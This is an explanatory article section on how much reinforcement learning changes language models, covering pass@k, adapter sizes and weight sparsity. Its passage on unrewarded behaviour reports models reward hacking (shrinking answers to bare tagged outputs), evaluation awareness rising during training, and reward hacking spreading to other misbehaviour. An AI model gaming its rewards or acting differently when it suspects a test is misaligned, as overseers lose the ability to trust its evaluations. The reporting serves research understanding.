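The more attempts a model gets, the more often it succeeds by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

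To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the result is the same in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

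The choice of k is a more serious problem. If k is too small, pass@k measures reliability. In the opening example, RL raises pass@64 from 73% to almost 100% on a problem that the base model could already solve. If k is too large, the base model gets credit for solutions that nobody could use. A problem that it solves once in 100,000 attempts counts as solvable, but a GRPO run with 16 attempts per problem would almost never produce a correct solution.

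There is also no natural upper limit for k. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has some probability under the base model, including a proof that nobody has found yet. Given unlimited attempts, even an untrained network would solve everything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic 128 to 1,024 attempts. That is a good defense of their results, but it means the base model "bounds" RL only relative to some number of attempts.

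Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and discarded the least likely tokens, which together hold about 5% of the probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the temperature alone makes the second token about 21 times rarer, and the cutoff then removes it. These settings therefore ruled out some solutions that the base model could otherwise have written. If anything, this makes it more impressive that the base models caught up.

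A more informative measure would be how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. For a problem whose success rate rises from 2% to 80%, the base model needs 80 attempts. For KARL's biomedical reports, it needs about eight. This measure would let a developer compare the cost of an RL run with the cost of extra attempts, without first deciding what counts as a new ability.

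### Behavior that nobody rewarded

The policy gradient also reinforces tokens that did not help an attempt succeed. Zhao's small models came to use one style of quotation mark in their code comments, although the reward depended only on the answer.

Some of these side effects are useful. When the search history of Databricks' agent KARL gets too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Databricks rewarded only the final answer, not the summaries. Even so, when the trained model summarized the starting model's searches, the starting model's score rose from 44% to 54%.

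Another side effect is that models can learn to exploit the reward. Du and colleagues trained one model so heavily that its answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. The model wrote only the tagged answer and still earned high rewards, but it kept writing full solutions to new problems.

A model needs some starting ability to find such shortcuts, just as it does to find good solutions. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to use an exploit it is too weak ever to produce. Even after researchers had primed it to cheat, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended), while Qwen models of similar size did not. Rewarding correct reasoning steps as well as correct answers can help. When Zhang and colleagues did this, pass@1 on their hardest problems rose by 4 to 5 points and the models made fewer reasoning errors.

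RL can also change how a model behaves during tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it may be in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. By the standard of pass@k, the model learned nothing new, since a behavior that occurs in 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. But safety tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way outside tests, and a tenfold increase in evaluation awareness makes that assumption much less secure.

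In an Anthropic study from the same year, a model that had learned to hack its rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. One plausible reason is that people who cheat in one situation often cheat in others, and pretraining text reflects this. RL that pushes a model toward cheating may therefore make it more likely to do other things that cheats do. A developer who tests the model only on the tasks it was rewarded for would miss this other misbehavior.

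## How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

Researchers can measure how much RL changes a model by comparing its weights (another word for parameters) before and after training, since its answers alone don't show this. They can also let RL train only a small add-on and check whether the model still improves. In mathematics, very small changes are enough to improve the model, though this is partly because the unchanged weights already supply most of the ability it needs.

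### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the scale of the change. At rank 1, B and A together contain 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 in W. Their product still changes every entry of W, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same row.

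The size of the smallest adapter that matches full training is an upper limit on how much information RL needs to add to a model. If a model with a 10-megabyte adapter scores as well as one trained in full, RL needed to add at most 10 megabytes to reach that score. The limit applies only to that base model, because an adapter does nothing without the frozen weights.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. In RL on mathematics problems, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL runs. The company first used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's pretraining data was known to improve mathematical performance, which would have made it harder to see what RL taught. A rank-1 adapter for this Llama model has about 3 million parameters,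 or 0.04% of the total. Tests with Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger and harder set of problems gave almost identical learning curves for adapters of different sizes and for full fine-tuning. The models with adapters also learned to backtrack and check their work.

In SFT on large datasets, by contrast, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. The company's explanation is that the adapters ran out of capacity. Earlier research had found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a 3-million-parameter adapter can store about 6 million bits. Text typically has a surprisal of about 1 bit per token for a trained model, so memorizing 10 million tokens of examples would take about 10 million bits. The company's RL run on MATH provided only 320,000 bits, at one bit per episode.

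Memorizing a dataset takes more capacity than learning something general from it, so the SFT figure overestimates the capacity needed. An adapter can also fail because it is in the wrong place. Adapters with 250 million parameters in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters with 240 million in the layers that process each token separately.

A LoRA adapter may also fail because its rank is too high. *Structure Over Scale* reports that under GRPO, raising the rank beyond a threshold can permanently collapse a model's performance. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a high rank could make training unstable even if a low rank is sufficient. Thinking Machines Lab may have seen no such collapse because it chose learning rates carefully.

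### Thirteen parameters

Rank 1 still requires millions of parameters, because B and A have to match the dimensions of each weight matrix. Morris and colleagues removed this minimum with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \cdots + v_u P_u$$

U, Σ and V are calculated from W by a standard method that finds the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P_i are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which many weight matrices can share. Each v_i scales a fixed pattern of changes across the network.

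With 13 such numbers (26 bytes at 16 bits each), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after RL and 83% after SFT. With 120, it reached 95% after RL and 84% after SFT.

How much the model gained is less clear, because the paper gives two starting scores for the untrained model: 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results. Training 13 parameters added 15 points if the first figure is right, but less than 4 if the second is, and in that case the SFT version did worse than the untrained model. The table also lists 76.0% as the starting score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so someone may have mixed up the two. But both figures could be right if they come from different prompts or graders. About 12 points of the model's score would then depend on how the test presents questions and reads answers, and most of the 15-point gain could come from learning the expected format, which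 would take very few bits.

The harder tests provide better evidence. The next table gives scores, as percentages, after RL on difficult problems. The average covers GSM8K and five harder sets of mathematics problems.

| Parameters trained | 7B-Instruct: average | 7B-Instruct: AIME 2024 | 7B-Math: average | 7B-Math: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 3.3 | 37.2 | 13.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 16.0 | not reported | not reported |
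| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 43.7 | 20.0 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 26.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 20.0 | 59.5 | 40.0 |

For the Instruct model, training 13 parameters achieved two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%. For the mathematics model, training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of the gain, and training even 100,000 left it 10 points short of full fine-tuning on AIME. That gap is only three problems, because AIME has 30. The top and bottom rows of the table also come from another team's experiments. Even so, the table doesn't show that a few bytes are always enough. The Instruct model had already been fine-tuned, which may have left less for RL to change.

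Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Both patterns make sense if the adapter mainly brings out what the model has already learned, since larger models and those that have seen more mathematics have more to draw on. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style has to change, for instance toward longer answers. Their results cover only mathematics.

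The comparison between RL and SFT also changed the source of the answers along with the training method. In SFT, the model imitated the dataset's answers, while in RL it learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

### A trained update in under a kilobyte

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed trained updates for a different purpose. They wanted to prove that a model's accuracy on its training problems would carry over to new problems of the same kind. A file of C bits can describe at most 2ᶜ different updates. If that number is small compared with the amount of data, it is very unlikely that any of those updates scores much better on the training problems than it deserves. With m training problems, the main part of the penalty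 for possible luck is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits and m was 456,285, which gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points. Smaller terms bring the total to about 11 points. An adapter with a million 16-bit parameters would have a penalty of more than 300 points, which is too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

To make the update small enough, the researchers first trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, using RL and a rank-64 adapter. They then used on-policy distillation to train a copy of the same base model with TinyLoRA, which had 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting updates were well below the target of a few kilobytes given in Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary from the investment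 firm where part of the team works.

| Subject | Size of update (bits) | Size of update (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,426 | 428 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 | 464 |
| Mathematics | 7,726 | 966 |
| Database queries | 7,987 | 998 |

The compressed models kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In each subject, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy.

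This guarantee has limited practical value. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. A developer could test the finished model on 4,096 unused problems and get a guarantee within about 2 or 3 points without compression. The sizes in the table are more useful here. The teacher's RL run included about 102,000 attempts, which could supply at most 102,000 bits at one bit each. Less than a tenth of that was enough to store most of the result.

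Formatting may again explain part of the gain. For database queries, the model had to put its final query inside a particular tag, and it lost a point for a malformed answer. The base model's average reward was only 0.04. The mathematics update also raised the guaranteed score on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. Both subjects required the final answer in the same kind of box, so this apparently broad transfer may include the answer format as well as any reasoning.

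The experiment also helps with the question that Morris and colleagues left open. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, as SFT does, yet it worked with an adapter of only 3,984 parameters. It earned about 10% more reward in training than RL with an adapter of the same size, and when Zhu and colleagues left distillation out, their guarantees fell by 15% on average. SFT's trouble with tiny adapters therefore probably comes more from imitating another author's text than from having a loss on every token. However, the teacher was an RL-trained version of the same base model, so the student needed to change only a little.

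### How many weights change

An adapter shows how small a change can be, but ordinary RL can change every weight. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after ordinary RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, including 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compared with only 6–15% after SFT.

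These updates were sparse, meaning that they changed few weights, but they weren't low-rank. A change to only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix affects one entry in 4,096 but can have the full rank of 4,096, whereas a rank-1 adapter can change every entry. The updates from RL used more than 99% of the available rank on average, so ordinary RL doesn't produce the low-rank updates that LoRA imposes, even though such updates would be enough.

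Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on each test. In one run, the new model's overall score on MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original. The frozen weights apparently didn't need to change. But a developer has to complete a full run to identify these weights, so the finding doesn't directly reduce the compute needed for training.

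As with the tiny adapters, the sparsity seems to depend mostly on whether the training text resembles what the model would write, not on the reward. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size made almost no difference.

### Rounding

Some of this sparsity comes from how computers store numbers. Most of these models use BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 disappears when the software rounds the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by up to 0.00001 after training. With a much stricter threshold, the share of unchanged weights falls from 81% to 52% for one model trained with PPO,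 but barely changes for others.

Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can build up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined that copy in a GRPO run and found that only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update, but most of the changes were too small to remain after rounding to lower precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the learning rate is the main influence on how many changes remain. RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because large updates make RL training unstable.

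RL changes fewer stored weights than SFT, even after allowing for the number format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for BF16 and found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. But "a small subnetwork" is a misleading description if almost every weight receives some update. Researchers would also need to compare RL and SFT at equal learning rates to tell how much of the difference comes from RL itself.

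### Distance from the base model and forgetting

The number of weights an update changes is a poor predictor of whether a model keeps its other abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, measured on the new task. They also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT at a similar level of performance on that task. Many different models can solve the same task, and on-policy RL tends toward the ones closest to the original model.

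For example, suppose a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts. The closest model by KL divergence that always succeeds is the old one with its failures removed and its correct answers kept in the same proportions. Each correct answer becomes four times as likely, so the KL divergence from the old model is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give one particular written solution, to which the old model gave a probability of one in a billion, the new model also always succeeds, but its KL divergence from the old model is about 30 bits.

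SFT on the model's own correct answers would also start toward the nearer solution, so this advantage comes more from on-policy training than from rewards. A small KL divergence on one task also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. InstructGPT, for example, got worse at reading comprehension.

### What a few bytes can do

Twenty-six bytes can store six ten-digit telephone numbers but not a method for solving word problems, so a model that gets better at them with a 26-byte update must already have most of what it needs to solve them. The same reasoning applies to the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to bring out a pretrained model's abilities. Du and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since adding a few features to the original model's activity raised its score about as much as RL had.

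But selecting an existing behavior can have a very large effect. Suppose a model begins a worked solution in 1% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. Raising the score of the token that begins a worked solution by 6.9 nats multiplies its odds by about 1,000, so the model begins a worked solution in 91% of attempts. On a problem it can solve only step by step, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

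Tiny changes to many weights can also add up. A unit in a network may sum 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If every input is 1 and every weight rises by 0.00001, the sum rises by 0.04. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.0006. A gradient pushes weights in a coordinated direction, so the average size of the changes understates their effect.

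The size of an update also doesn't show how much training it took to find. Morris and colleagues trained as few as 13 numbers on GSM8K. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts.

### Longer runs and agents

All the adapter experiments were small by the standards of current RL, and most used mathematics problems with a single answer. The database task, in which the model could run trial queries for up to five turns, was the closest to an agent's work. It needed the largest of the four updates, but by only a few hundred bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts, but didn't test, that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, since the run's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most about 5.3 million bits.

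By the same arithmetic, adapters should have room for much longer runs. If a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model can store 6 million bits, a rank-32 adapter can store about 190 million, enough for 100 million episodes with pass/fail rewards. Detailed rewards would fill that capacity faster, as would training the model to predict the error messages and documents an agent reads.

A model can learn badly even when its adapter has enough storage. The mathematics model that Morris and colleagues tested could store about 200,000 bits in its 100,000 trained parameters. That is roughly the most information that its approximately 205,000 pass/fail rewards could have supplied, yet the model still scored below full fine-tuning. Long agent tasks could widen that gap if they require the model to build new skills instead of using existing ones more reliably, or leave it unchanged if most of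 the gain comes from habits such as checking results before moving on.

*SparseRL-Sync* found the same gap between 32-bit and rounded weights in all five of its settings, including one for agents. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a run over time and found that the share of unchanged weights fell, then leveled off at around 80%. Neither result shows how much an agent's behavior changed.

Weight comparisons are also harder to interpret for finished products. To make R1, DeepSeek ran SFT on about 4.3 billion tokens, many of them written by a model that had been through RL. At 1 bit per token, those tokens hold far more information than a small adapter could store, even though the reasoning in those examples came from RL. Outsiders would need the weights from immediately before and after the RL stage to measure the effect of RL alone, and closed laboratories don't publish either set.
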